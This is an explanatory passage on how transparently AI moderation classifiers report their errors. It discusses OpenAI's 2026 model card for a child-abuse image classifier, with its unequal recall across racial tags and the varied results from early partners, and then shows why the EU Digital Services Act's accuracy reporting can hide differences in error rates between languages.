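OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document about a model's design, tests and limits, on 16 November for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The card has no results by language because it concerns images, but it is a good example of how much a provider can tell operators about unequal errors.

Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal in OpenAI's classifier caught 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed images tagged as Black 2.5 to 4 times as often. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the gap, want it to investigate the cause, and say that companies avoid such disclosures for fear of criticism or legal liability. No other provider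 publishes a comparable model card, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI's classifier is worse than the rest.

An operator can't do much about this gap by moving thresholds, because it would first have to guess the race of the child in each image. Software can usually recognise a widely spoken language, so a similar table for text would be easier to act on. OpenAI's document for its text moderation model has no such table.

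According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the card also explains why precision on test images can differ greatly from precision on live traffic. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that, based on tests on live uploads, OpenAI estimated the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones.

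Results from early partners are harder to compare. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The fal figure is a precision, but the invideo AI figure also depends on what the company bans people for. SafetyKit instead reported how many cases the classifier detected, which was 90% of those involving drawings or animations. To learn from each other's results, operators need to agree on what to count.

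OpenAI gives the classifier only to organisations that can review flagged images and report them to the American clearing house for such material. A provider could attach a similar condition to text moderation by requiring human review before an app removes posts in an untested language. The condition might shut out the many small developers that have no safety team. ROOST offers them free software called Coop, which has review queues and appeals, but they would still need reviewers who can read the language, such as Somali.

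Coop also displays a model card for every outside tool by default, even if the provider left its fields empty. An empty field for Somali would at least warn the operator. ROOST has an interest in the classifier's success, since OpenAI integrated it with Coop at launch, and one of Rodriguez's co-authors works there.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish moderation reports at least twice a year. The reports must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation for each official language of the member states. Hartmann and colleagues observe that such duties assume someone can measure harmful content.

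The Act doesn't define accuracy as recall or the false-positive rate, so a platform could, for example, report how often it reverses automated removals on appeal. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts automatically in each of two languages. In the first, 100 removals are wrong and users get 40 reversed. In the second, 300 are wrong, but few users appeal and only five succeed. By this measure, the platform's accuracy is 96% in the first language and 99.5% in the second, although it made three times as many mistakes in the second. The figures would also leave out harmful posts the platform missed.

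To make the figures useful for comparing languages, platforms would need to estimate both error rates on random samples. They could report the false-positive rate with fairly little work by checking a sample of automated removals, including those nobody appealed. Estimating recall would take much more work, especially in languages with few users, such as Maltese.

The duty also misses many of the cases where operators most need help. It applies to very large platforms, which can afford to test their own systems, but not to small apps that rely on a provider's default flag. And it covers only the EU's official languages, so a platform could comply without publishing anything about Arabic, Turkish or Somali, which many people in Europe speak.
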